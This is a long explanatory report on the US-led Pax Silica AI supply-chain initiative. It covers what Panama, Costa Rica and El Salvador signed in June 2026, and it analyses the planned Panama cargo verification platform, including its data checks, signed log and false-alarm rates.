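# What Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador contribute to Pax Silica, the US-led AI supply-chain initiative

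## What Pax Silica is and how it works

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to build up the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI) among countries that Washington trusts, so that those chains depend less on China. The department launched it at a summit in December 2025, and Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, leads it. Countries join by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, a short political text that had 26 signatories by late October 2026. Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador signed in June 2026. The initiative's name is Latin for "silicon peace" and is modelled on "Pax Romana".

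### The supply chain behind AI

AI systems run on specialized chips, and no single country makes those chips from start to finish. Mining companies and refiners supply the minerals that go into chips, magnets, wiring and batteries. Chip factories then fabricate the chips, using lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, mentions this bottleneck. In the last stage of production, called assembly, testing and packaging, other plants, often in other countries, cut the finished silicon, then mount, connect and check it. Freight companies carry the parts between these stages by sea and air, passing through customs in several countries. The finished chips go into data centers, large buildings full of computers where companies train and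 run AI models. Data centers need a lot of electricity and cooling.

Washington worries most about the early part of this chain. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them during a tariff dispute with the United States. It is also expanding production of older, cheaper chips, which are still used in cars, appliances and power equipment. The Congressional Research Service projects that China could account for 38.2% of world production of these chips by 2030. Washington also worries about customers. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe growing US concern that India is becoming dependent on Chinese technology, and that partners such as the United Arab Emirates are working with China on their AI capacity.

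### What the Declaration commits a country to

The founding summit took place in Washington on December 12, 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists the seven countries that signed the Declaration at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full text of the Declaration, which is about 550 words long.

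Much of the Pax Silica declaration is preamble about prosperity and the importance of AI. After that, signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on every layer of the technology supply chain, from software and AI models through chips and manufacturing to minerals and energy. The list includes transportation logistics, which gives a country like Panama, with ports and a canal but no chip factories, a place in the initiative.

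Signatories also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which is probably the most attractive line in the document for a small country. Carnegie Endowment researchers read this as a reversal of US policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The researchers note that the new offer of access came with no licensing requirements, at least as of March 2026.

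In return, members take on aims directed at China, without naming it. They want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect private investment from dumping and from state-backed overcapacity, in which government subsidies lead factories to produce more than the market can absorb. They agree that it is important to coordinate how each member enforces its own rules, to keep "countries or entities of concern" away from sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They intend to cooperate on investment security, which in practice means screening foreign investors. They also seek to keep the communications networks, fiber-optic cables and data centers they build free from control by such countries and entities.

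The text is not legally binding. Its operative sentences use the verbs "encourage", "believe", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend", and it contains no deadlines or measurable targets. It has no clause on public money; the signatories refer instead to mobilizing the financial power of private industry. It also has no body to monitor compliance, no penalty for ignoring the text and no procedure for leaving. The only mention of enforcement concerns each government's own policies.

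The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), an August 24 letter asking the cabinet to consider joining, states that the Declaration is not an international treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international or national law. The ministry expected political benefits instead, including closer ties with the United States and a better image among investors. Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica*, an Italian account, likewise calls the text a declaration of intent. A government that signed and then did nothing would therefore break no law, but it might well harm its relations with Washington, which could matter more to a small country.

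The wording has also changed since the summit. The draft *Pax Silica Declaration* that went to the Lithuanian cabinet is milder than the December text in several places:

| Subject | December 2025 text | Draft put to Lithuania's government, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Trump | A paragraph recalls his call for a new era of economic diplomacy | No such paragraph |
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
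| Overcapacity | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Non-market practices | Those "of third countries" | No mention of third countries |
| Threats to technology and infrastructure | "countries or entities of concern" | No mention of who poses the threat |
| Networks and data centers | "only trusted information networks", free from control by countries or entities of concern | "trusted information networks" |

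The last two rows matter most because they determine how explicitly a signatory turns away from Chinese equipment. It is unclear which version Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador signed. The milder one probably existed when they joined, since the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs had consulted other ministries on the Declaration's text in a letter dated June 3, about three weeks earlier.

Critics commonly say that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America lists these complaints in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but still thinks the initiative is the best placed among similar groupings. Its non-binding form also makes it easier to join, since a government can generally sign a political declaration without asking its legislature to ratify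 it.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The State Department presented another text for signature at the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, commonly called the "AI Opportunity Statement". Thirty-five countries signed it on June 25, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and Helberg described it as a shared commitment on AI for the years ahead.

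The statement concerns how governments should treat AI at home. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reports in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) that the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. ITIF gives a gentler description, in which the statement is about widening access to AI, encouraging its development and use, and strengthening digital infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible, since the Trump administration regards light regulation as a way to speed up adoption. A country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, and the figure of 35 countries counts only the statement's signatories.

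### The Pax Silica Fund

The Pax Silica Fund is the only part of the initiative that involves public money, and most of what is known about it comes from announcements. On March 23, 2026, Helberg said that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium and administer it. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi, as other participants. Helberg also said that the consortium's investors would have up to $1 trillion in assets under management, which is not a pledge to spend that amount on Pax Silica projects.

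The State Department formally announced the Pax Silica Fund on March 26. As quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*, the department "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million in foreign assistance to infrastructure, manufacturing, and the extraction and processing of critical minerals. MLex's *US launches critical minerals fund under new initiative* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a fund for critical minerals projects overseas. In an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Helberg described the Fund as a way to "leverage public dollars", that is, to use a modest government stake in the hope of attracting much larger private investments.

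The Fund's money may come from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $500 million over five years for the State Department to spend on international technology security and semiconductor supply chains. The department calls the money "foreign assistance funding", which does not show whether it comes from the Act.

Before the department can pay out any of the announced $250 million, Congress has to appropriate the money and the department has to obligate it (commit it legally to a recipient). *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) looked for evidence of each step and could not establish how much had been appropriated, obligated or paid. Bureaucracy Times is a little-known site, and a failed search of public records is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Still, the $250 million is best treated as a stated intention until better evidence appears.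 In a statement accompanying its 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. That request is committee guidance, and Bureaucracy Times found no confirmation that it had become law.

The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) also calls for proposals for a cargo verification system planned for Panama.

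Membership can also bring large industrial projects. The government of the Philippines, which joined in April 2026, has agreed to develop a zone of about 4,000 acres for advanced manufacturing and AI-related industry at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports official estimates that the zone could use up to 90 million liters of water a day. Maxwell also reports protests by tens of thousands of people, some of whom fear that the zone will strain water and power supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta.

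### Who belongs

Published counts of the membership differ, partly because the group kept growing and partly because writers count different things. Lists of the founders also differ. NE Global lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the December 2025 signatories. Both took part in the summit, but the Emirates did not sign until January 2026, and the Netherlands first joined as a "non-signing partner".

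Qatar also signed in January, and India in February. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives the number of signatories as eleven, which fits late March or early April 2026, after Sweden joined and before Finland did. The biggest increase came with the June summit, when ten countries signed in one week, according to MLex. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the European Union joined then as a body, while Germany and Greece signed separately. Bean, writing after the summit, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest, and other lists of signatories leave it out. ITIF counts 25 signatories in August.

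Paraguay became the 26th member of Pax Silica when it signed on October 23, 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026). It offered hydropower and critical minerals.

Ten governments formed an inner circle on November 15, 2026, when they signed a further text at a retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names them as the seven countries that signed the original Declaration at its launch and the next three to sign it, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign the new text within days, according to Maxwell.

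The San Francisco Declaration is more specific than its predecessor about what members want to protect. It covers sensitive technology, including the know-how and manufacturing capacity behind it, and critical infrastructure, which means ports, transport and logistics networks, communications, energy and the digital platforms that connect them. The ten governments plan five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on secure industrial hubs, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador were not among the ten, even though Panama's main contribution to Pax Silica is its ports and logistics.

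## What the three countries signed and the roles Helberg gave them

The second Pax Silica summit took place at the US Institute of Peace in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026. Helberg presented two texts for signature, the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement. Only the Declaration makes its signatories members. Panama and Costa Rica certainly became members. The evidence that El Salvador did is less direct but still strong.

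| Country | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panama | Signed, June 25 or 26 | Probably signed |
| Costa Rica | Signed, most likely June 26 | Probably signed |
| El Salvador | Almost certainly signed, June 25 or 26 | Probably signed |

### The two days in Washington

Helberg chaired the summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also took part and that private companies joined some sessions. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that officials from at least two dozen countries came looking for partnerships and investment.

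On Thursday, June 25, Helberg told the audience that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had already joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week. Panama and Costa Rica had therefore probably not signed when he spoke. But The National published a list of members the same day that included Costa Rica and left out Panama, Chile and El Salvador. The list probably mixes countries that had signed with some that were about to.

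Panama attended at Helberg's invitation. The delegation's leaders were Julio Moltó, the minister of commerce and industry, and Eduardo Ortega Barría, the national secretary for science, technology and innovation, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Panamá fortalece su estrategia tecnológica en la Cumbre Pax Silica de Washington*. Neither man's office runs the canal or the ports, so the government may have seen the summit mainly as a chance to win technology investment.

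Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica* (2026) reported the accession as complete at about ten o'clock local time on Friday morning, and La Estrella de Panamá's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) also reported that Panama had completed it by signing. Panama must therefore have signed late on Thursday or early on Friday.

Costa Rica's date is a little clearer. Murillo (2026), in *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías*, wrote on June 26 that the country was becoming a member "this Friday". The main evidence against that date is Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom*, which gives June 25 as the day ten additional countries signed the Declaration but files the event under June 26. Friday is the better guess because Murillo was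 writing specifically about Costa Rica. The exact day matters little, since the Declaration is not legally binding.

It is less clear who signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The State Department published the names of all 35 signatories on June 26, but The National and Jewish Insider give only the number. Panama and Costa Rica probably signed, since both were joining a US initiative that same week and this was a second, equally loose text from the same host. Signing would not show how either government regulates AI at home. Helberg summarized the statement as "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", which a government could endorse while still passing a fairly strict AI law.

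### Did El Salvador join?

Helberg did not name El Salvador when he listed the new members on Thursday, so a reader who saw only the reports of his speech could reasonably conclude that the country had signed nothing but the AI Opportunity Statement.

Helberg named nine new parties on Thursday. MLex reports that on Friday the State Department announced that ten new countries had signed onto Pax Silica that week, so Helberg had left out at least one.

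Two countries outside Helberg's list may have joined at the summit or soon afterwards. Fourteen countries belonged to Pax Silica before the summit. Helberg's nine are eight countries and the European Union, which brings the total to 22 countries, the number Jewish Insider reported. But a photo caption in The National gives 24 countries, as does Bean, and ITIF's August count is equivalent to 24 countries plus the European Union. El Salvador would be one of the two additional countries. The other could be Italy, which Helberg expected to join soon.

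Arithmetic alone can't identify the missing country, but the US government's own conduct very nearly does. The US Embassy in El Salvador welcomed the country as a new member of Pax Silica, according to Dinero, a Salvadoran business site. An embassy would be unlikely to use that word for a country that had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement. Dinero also describes an induction ceremony at which Christopher Landau, the US Deputy Secretary of State, spoke about El Salvador's signing. (The site gives his title as Under Secretary, a rank lower.)

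The Salvadoran article *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (Alas, 2026) also reports that the country officially joined during the summit, where representatives of more than twenty nations signed a joint declaration. That number is closer to the membership of Pax Silica than to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but the journalist could easily have treated the two texts as one.

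The date is less certain. On June 25, El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Strengthens Global AI Leadership Through Strategic PaxSilica Alliance* (2026) reported that Milena Mayorga, the Salvadoran ambassador in Washington, had called "the declaration signed under the PaxSilica initiative" a historic step. She could have meant the Pax Silica Declaration or the AI Opportunity Statement, which was also open for signature that day. The article describes the contents as AI development, innovation and secure supply chains. Supply chains would normally suggest the Pax Silica Declaration, but the UAE Embassy in Washington's summary of the AI Opportunity Statement also lists resilient technology supply chains, alongside pro-innovation policy and private research.

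The simplest explanation is that El Salvador signed the AI Opportunity Statement on Thursday and the Declaration on Thursday or Friday. But Mayorga's remarks on Thursday may already have been about the Declaration, in which case they are not evidence about the Statement.

### What the governments hoped to gain

All three countries presented membership as a route to investment, but they had different industries in mind.

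Panamanian coverage concentrated on chips and AI. Panamá América says the signing confirms the country as a destination for foreign investment, innovation and specialized jobs in high-value industries. Crítica's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar el desarrollo tecnológico* (2026) uses very similar language, probably because both newspapers drew on the same government release. It lists semiconductors, AI and digital infrastructure as the sectors that could benefit. La Estrella de Panamá also puts semiconductors first. This emphasis suggests that Panama wants membership to help it enter industries where it is still weak.

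Costa Rica had a more specific goal. Estrategia & Negocios' *Costa Rica se incorpora a iniciativa Pax Silica para desarrollo de tecnologías* (2026) presents the accession as a decisive step in a national strategy to make the country a significant player in the global semiconductor industry. Costa Rica had that strategy before the summit and was fitting Pax Silica into it.

Mayorga presented El Salvador's entry partly as recognition of its progress in digitizing public services and adopting new technologies. She credited a group of international specialists led by Stacy Herbert, who runs the government's Bitcoin Office. She also called El Salvador a regional leader in health, education, data centers, nuclear energy and financial security related to Bitcoin. Some of this is ambition; El Salvador has no nuclear power plant, for example.

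Alas connects the accession to more concrete projects, including Nemotron (a family of AI models from the chip company Nvidia), a state telehealth service called DoctorSV, and AI tools in public schools. DoctorSV launched in 2025, so Pax Silica is not responsible for it. At most, membership could help such projects find foreign partners.

The Declaration guarantees no member any investment or jobs, so none of these hopes rests on a promise in it. At the summit, Helberg did announce one general offer to members, a training program for entrepreneurs, engineers and manufacturing leaders called the Foundry School. The State Department is setting it up with Stanford University, which is also to develop a curriculum that institutions in any member country could adopt. This training may be more useful than the Declaration to Costa Rica and Panama, which both want skilled jobs in the chip industry.

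El Salvador also had other business with Washington. *U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau Highlights El Salvador's Support* (2026), published by El Salvador in English, reports that Mayorga and the foreign minister, Alexandra Hill, met Landau again about a week after the summit. The headline mentions both Pax Silica and El Salvador's support for Venezuela. Mayorga said she consistently talks to US officials about what Salvadorans living in the United States contribute to the country's economy and society. For a government with that priority, goodwill in Washington may matter as much as any technology project.

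### Helberg's description of the three

Helberg reportedly called Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador "friendly states" that supply "logistics, infrastructure and digital services". Neither phrase appears in Jewish Insider's or The National's account of his summit speech, and both may be a reporter's paraphrase or a translation, so they are weak evidence of what Helberg thinks each country should do.

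Even taken at face value, the description covers the three countries as a group and does not match services to countries. Logistics could be Panama's role, but digital services fits Costa Rica badly, because the country's own account of joining is about semiconductors, which the description leaves out. Digital services fits El Salvador only in part, because the ones Mayorga praised are those the Salvadoran government provides to its own citizens, and a well-run telehealth app does not obviously help anyone in another country build or run AI systems.

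On June 25, Helberg announced a project for "Pax partners that ship high-value AI supply chain products through Panama" and $50 million in US money for a platform to speed up those shipments. This gives Panama a specific role: other members' goods pass through it, and the United States will try out its cargo verification system there first. Neither account of the speech includes a comparable announcement for Costa Rica or El Salvador.

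Argentina and Chile, the other two Latin American countries on Helberg's list, have a more obvious place at the start of the supply chain. Both mine lithium for batteries, and Chile is the world's largest producer of copper, which is used in wiring and power equipment. Helberg is credited with assigning them minerals and energy, but neither of the two accounts of his speech includes that assignment. The nearest documented cases are Kazakhstan and Paraguay. At the summit, Helberg announced that the United States and Kazakhstan would set up an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and he hoped that a handful of similar zones would follow in other member countries. Paraguay offered hydropower and minerals in October, according to The Rio Times. Countries can pledge minerals and electricity in identifiable quantities, but it is much harder to say what a country has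 promised when it offers "digital services".

The word "friendly" is easier to support than the list of services. In March 2026, President Trump hosted Latin American and Caribbean leaders at the "Shield of the Americas" summit. Znojek (2026), in *The United States Hosts the "Shield of the Americas" Summit*, writes that the invited leaders were ideologically close to Trump, backed his policies or worked closely with Washington. They included the presidents or presidents-elect of Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Argentina and Chile. At the Pax Silica ceremony in June, Landau called El Salvador a reliable partner, and the US Embassy called it a valuable ally.

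But political closeness can't be the whole explanation. Trump also invited the leaders of Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago, and Helberg named none of those countries as joining Pax Silica in June. Helberg has also played down ideology as a test for membership, telling Jewish Insider in February that Israel and Qatar had both signed because "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". That may be true of the Middle Eastern members, but the Latin American countries that joined in June all already got on well with the Trump administration, so it is difficult to tell whether supply chains or political closeness mattered more.

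The Declaration assigns no country a role, so signing it did not commit any of the three to the role Helberg described. Panama endorsed the same list of supply-chain layers as Germany and Japan. Helberg's labels mostly describe strengths that the three countries already had, or that Washington believes they have. Panama is a partial exception because Helberg attached a project and a sum of money to its role, but he announced a US plan to work in Panama, not a Panamanian promise to deliver something.

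## The cargo verification system planned for Panama

The Panama project is a planned computer platform that would check shipments of AI hardware, chips and critical minerals in transit, so that customs officers can release legitimate ones faster. An AFP report in Malay Mail compares it to a digital passport that certifies a shipment's origin and route. The U.S. Department of State set out the design in a call for proposals in the summer of 2026 and closed applications on August 20. The technical part of the call is a few paragraphs long and leaves most engineering decisions to the applicants.

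Helberg announced the project together with PaxPass, which Jewish Insider describes as an application for moving the goods that AI depends on. Bean uses "Pax Pass" as another name for the whole project. He is probably right, because the call offers the same $50 million that Helberg announced, although it doesn't use the name. Helberg said he chose Panama after visiting in May, because the country was interested, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*.

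The department wants the platform to provide both security and speed. For security, officials should be able to verify a shipment's provenance (where the goods and their parts came from), its chain of custody (everyone who held it on the way) and its compliance with the rules. Because every extra check takes time, the department plans to use preclearance, which means checking cargo early in its journey so that customs has less to do later. It calls the resulting trade corridor the "Silicon Highway".

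The call also presents the platform as a safer alternative to the "national transportation and logistics platform" of unnamed strategic competitors. The phrase almost certainly refers to LOGINK, a Chinese state platform that collects shipping data from ports and logistics companies and whose full English name is nearly identical. So the project is partly an attempt to give ports and shippers a US-backed platform for the same kind of data.

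### Collecting and scoring the paperwork

A hypothetical shipment shows how the parts would fit together. A factory in Taiwan assembles 120 AI servers, each with eight advanced chips, for a data center company in Texas. A freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport for others) packs them into containers, and a ship takes them to Balboa on Panama's Pacific coast. A train carries the containers to the Atlantic side, where another ship takes them to Houston. The example uses a sea route because it passes through more of the planned system, though a real cargo this valuable might well go by air.

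The department specifies which authorities should get the system's findings, but not who may open each underlying record. The right-hand column is therefore partly a guess:

| Data about the servers | Who supplies it | Who would see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importer security filing: maker, buyer, origin, type of goods | The Texas company or its customs agent | US customs; Panamanian customs only if someone shares it |
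| Manifest: containers, weights, descriptions | The shipping lines | Customs and port authorities |
| Commercial invoice: models and prices (optional) | The Taiwanese factory, through the importer | Customs, and possibly tax authorities |
| X-ray images | Customs or the terminal operator, whichever runs the scanner | Customs |
| Product photographs | The factory or the freight forwarder | Customs |
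| Log of each handover | The forwarder, terminals, railway and shipping lines | Customs and probably the companies involved |

The process would start with documents that companies already have to file. In an importer security filing, the importer tells customs who made the goods, who is buying them and where they come from. A manifest is the carrier's list of everything on board. For air freight, airlines or forwarders also submit shipment details before loading, as part of air cargo advance screening. The system would match the records for each shipment, look for anomalies and give the shipment a risk score.

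Simple arithmetic could reveal some problems. A server with eight AI chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 120 of them should weigh nearly 16 tonnes. If the manifest lists nine tonnes, either some servers are missing or the containers hold something else. An invoice price of $30,000 per server would be just as odd, because these servers sell for several hundred thousand dollars each.

This part of the plan has a gap, however, because the three kinds of mandatory data in the call match US customs programs, which cover cargo bound for the United States. The Houston shipment would generate these filings, but the same servers on their way to Chile or Costa Rica generally would not, unless the ship also stopped at a US port. For shipments without US filings, the builder would need to use declarations filed in Panama or the destination country, which may have different fields and deadlines.

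Even for the Houston shipment, the importer files with US customs, not Panama's, so either US customs would have to pass the data to Panama or the importer would have to submit it again. The department has not said which it intends. Passing the data on would require some agreement on confidentiality, and submitting it twice would add paperwork to a system meant to reduce it.

The department also wants tax authorities to receive the system's findings, which makes sense because governments lose revenue when importers understate prices. But the invoice, which is the best evidence of a false price, is the only document on the list that traders can withhold. Some honest companies may withhold it too, because prices are commercially sensitive and the call does not limit who can see them.

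### Comparing the goods with the declaration

Because documents can be consistent with each other and still be false, the preclearance service would also use evidence from the goods, such as x-ray images and high-resolution photographs. AI models would check this evidence for goods that do not match the declaration, unexpected densities and wrong quantities.

In the example, X-ray images of the containers should show regular stacks of similar boxes with dense metal parts inside. A model trained on earlier server shipments could detect an empty row or a block of much denser material. It could also estimate the number of boxes and compare it with the 120 on the invoice. Photographs would show model and serial numbers, which software could check against the manufacturer's list if the manufacturer agreed to provide one.

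These checks are probably good at finding missing servers or hidden contraband, but they are less suited to Washington's main concern, advanced chips reaching China through other countries. Two generations of AI chip can look very similar in an x-ray of a full container. Labels are also easy to change. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling ring whose workers had relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand. Shippers who take their own photographs can also choose what to leave out.

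The delay also depends on where the containers are inspected. Panama is the only pilot country in the first phase, so the simplest place to x-ray them is Balboa, after they come off the ship. A half-day inspection there delays them by half a day unless they would have been waiting for the train anyway. The department wants to move these checks earlier in the supply chain, for example to the warehouse in Taiwan where the forwarder packs the servers. That would save more time, but Taiwanese companies and probably Taiwan's customs service would have to cooperate. Taiwan is on the call's list of priority economies, but it could only join in the second phase.

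### The registry and the Fast Lane

Goods that pass preclearance become eligible for a registry of "known parties and trusted shippers". Customs authorities in participating countries would then give them expedited treatment, which the department calls the "Fast Lane".

The call's wording is ambiguous because goods pass the inspection but the registry lists companies. If the 120 servers pass, it is unclear whether only this shipment gets the Fast Lane or whether the Taiwanese factory gets it for future shipments too. Listing companies saves far more time, because customs can then skip most checks on their later cargo. It is also riskier, because one clean shipment is weak evidence about the next one. The third part of the plan includes continuous monitoring of trusted shippers, so the department probably means companies and expects to keep checking them.

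The department has not said how many clean shipments a company needs, what would get it removed from the registry, how it could appeal, or how much faster the Fast Lane should be. Customs officers in each country would still decide whether to release the goods, so the value of a place in the registry depends on what their governments agree to. The call does not mention US Customs and Border Protection, and the US is not on its list of priority countries, so the servers might move quickly through Panama and still face the normal wait in Houston.

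One applicant raised the possibility that a company building the system could also have its own cargo checked by it. A logistics firm, for instance, might help write the software that scores its competitors' shipments. In its *Questions and Answers* (2026), a collection of official replies to applicants, the U.S. State Department asks them to disclose any shipping, customs-brokerage or warehousing business and any commercial interest in how the system scores particular parties. The applicant also suggested safeguards such as outside audits and independent review of the builder's own shipments. The department adopted none of these and left them to the terms of the award.

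### How the signed log works

The last component is a log that records the goods' journey from a freight processing facility to the destination port. Each company that handles the containers adds an entry, and cryptography makes later changes to the log visible.

The first is a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. If someone changes a single digit in the file, the fingerprint changes completely. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. In symbols, the fingerprint of entry *n* is

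*h*(*n*) = H(event *n*, *h*(*n* − 1)),

where H is the hash function. Every fingerprint therefore depends on the whole history up to that point.

The other part is a digital signature. Each company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which everyone can see. The company signs its entry with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the entry and that it has not changed since.

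For the servers, the log might look like this:

1. The freight forwarder records 120 servers, the container numbers and the numbers on the seals, and signs.
2. The shipping line records that it loaded the containers in Taiwan, adds the fingerprint of entry 1, and signs.
3. The terminal operator at Balboa records that it unloaded them with the seals intact, adds the fingerprint of entry 2, and signs.
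4. The railway, the Atlantic terminal, the second shipping line and the port of Houston do the same in turn.

Suppose ten servers disappear on the way and the forwarder tries to hide the loss by changing "120" to "110" in entry 1. The fingerprint of entry 1 would then no longer match the one recorded in entry 2, which the shipping line has signed. To hide the change, the forwarder would have to rewrite every later entry and forge the signatures of all the other companies.

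The log is more accurately described as "tamper-evident" than "immutable", the department's term, because whoever runs the database can still alter it. Other participants can detect a change only if they have something to compare the log with. For example, an operator could delete the last two entries and leave a shorter log that looks valid, and the others would not notice unless they had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint. The builder would therefore need to give copies of the fingerprint to several independent parties, but the call does not address this.

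More importantly, the log can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the forwarder packs 110 servers and signs for 120, the log will preserve the false number. It will also show nothing wrong if a thief opens a container, swaps the contents and replaces the seal with a good copy. Someone still has to count the servers to catch a lie, but the signature identifies who vouched for the number, which makes lying riskier for a company that wants to stay in the registry.

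Repacking is another difficulty because seal numbers identify goods only while the container stays shut. If a warehouse in Panama opens it and divides the servers among three buyers, the log has to track individual machines instead of containers, probably by serial number. The U.S. State Department expects the platform to connect with the places where companies split up and recombine cargo, but it leaves the method to applicants.

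The log also covers only part of the supply chain that the department wants to cover. One of the project's aims is to track credentials from the mine through chip fabrication and logistics to the hardware's final location. The log begins when the finished servers reach a freight facility, so evidence about the chips inside them has to come from elsewhere. It ends at the destination port, so it won't show whether the buyer later resells the servers to a Chinese company. As Malay Mail notes, Washington is trying to stop third countries from serving as loopholes in its chip export controls, and resale after delivery is one way that could happen.

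### False alarms

If few shipments are misdeclared, most alarms from even a fairly accurate system would be false. The department has published no accuracy targets, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose 10,000 shipments go through the system and 50 are misdeclared. The system catches 90% of these, or 45, and misses five. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, or 199. Customs officers then face 244 alarms, of which only 45, about 18%, are real.

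The result is sensitive to both the error rate and how common misdeclaration is:

| Misdeclared shipments per 10,000 | Honest shipments wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2% | 244 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 95 | 47% |
| 5 | 2% | about 204 | 2% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for AI servers, since a few large manufacturers make most of them and have a lot to lose from false paperwork.

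An 18% hit rate would still be useful for security. If officers opened 244 of the 10,000 shipments at random, they would expect to find about one misdeclared shipment, compared with 45 if they followed the alarms.

The alarms' effect on delivery times is less clear. If each false alarm holds a shipment for a day, the 199 false alarms add 4,776 hours of delay. The other 9,756 shipments would each have to save about half an hour to offset that. That seems achievable wherever cargo now waits hours or days for customs. But a container that stays on its ship through the Panama Canal doesn't normally go through Panamanian customs clearance, so there is no wait to shorten. In Panama, the time savings would come mainly from goods unloaded there for import or for transfer to another ship or plane.

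Averages also don't show which companies are delayed. If a data center company's servers sit in Balboa for an extra day, the half hour that thousands of others saved doesn't help it. A company that is delayed several times may decide to ship by another route.

Combining the checks would reduce false alarms. Suppose that officers x-ray the 244 flagged shipments before opening any, and that the x-ray check confirms 90% of the real problems and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. About 50 alarms would remain, 80% of them real, but the system would miss nine or ten misdeclared shipments instead of five. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic. For example, a legal shipment of a new server model could trigger both checks because its price and x-ray image are both unfamiliar.

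The pilot could easily end without anyone finding any of this out. The U.S. Department of State lists shipments screened, precleared and flagged as examples of what the builder should count. A high number of flagged shipments could mean that the system catches a lot of fraud or that it raises many false alarms. To tell the difference, officers would have to record what they found after each alarm and inspect a random sample of the shipments that the system had passed. The department requires a baseline assessment at the start, which would be a good time to measure how long clearance takes now. Monitoring and evaluation plans count for 15 of the 100 points in its scoring, so applicants have some reason to propose better measures.

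### What the department has settled

One applicant asked whether different vendors could supply the credentials and the inspection technology as separate layers. In its official answer, the U.S. State Department said it wants a single system that combines digital and physical tracking data from the systems that customs, port operators and shippers already have. Companies can still share the work, since the department accepts groups of applicants and wants experience in both inspection and customs technology.

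The call does not quite fit this, because it allows up to three awards and a proposal does not have to cover every objective. If the department chose three companies that each built a part, someone would have to make the parts work together.

According to another answer, the platform must work with the software that freight forwarders, port authorities and customs agencies already use, rather than be a standalone product. This should make it easier for companies to join, because their staff would not need to enter the same data into another program. It also makes the platform harder to build, since each of those systems may describe the same container differently.

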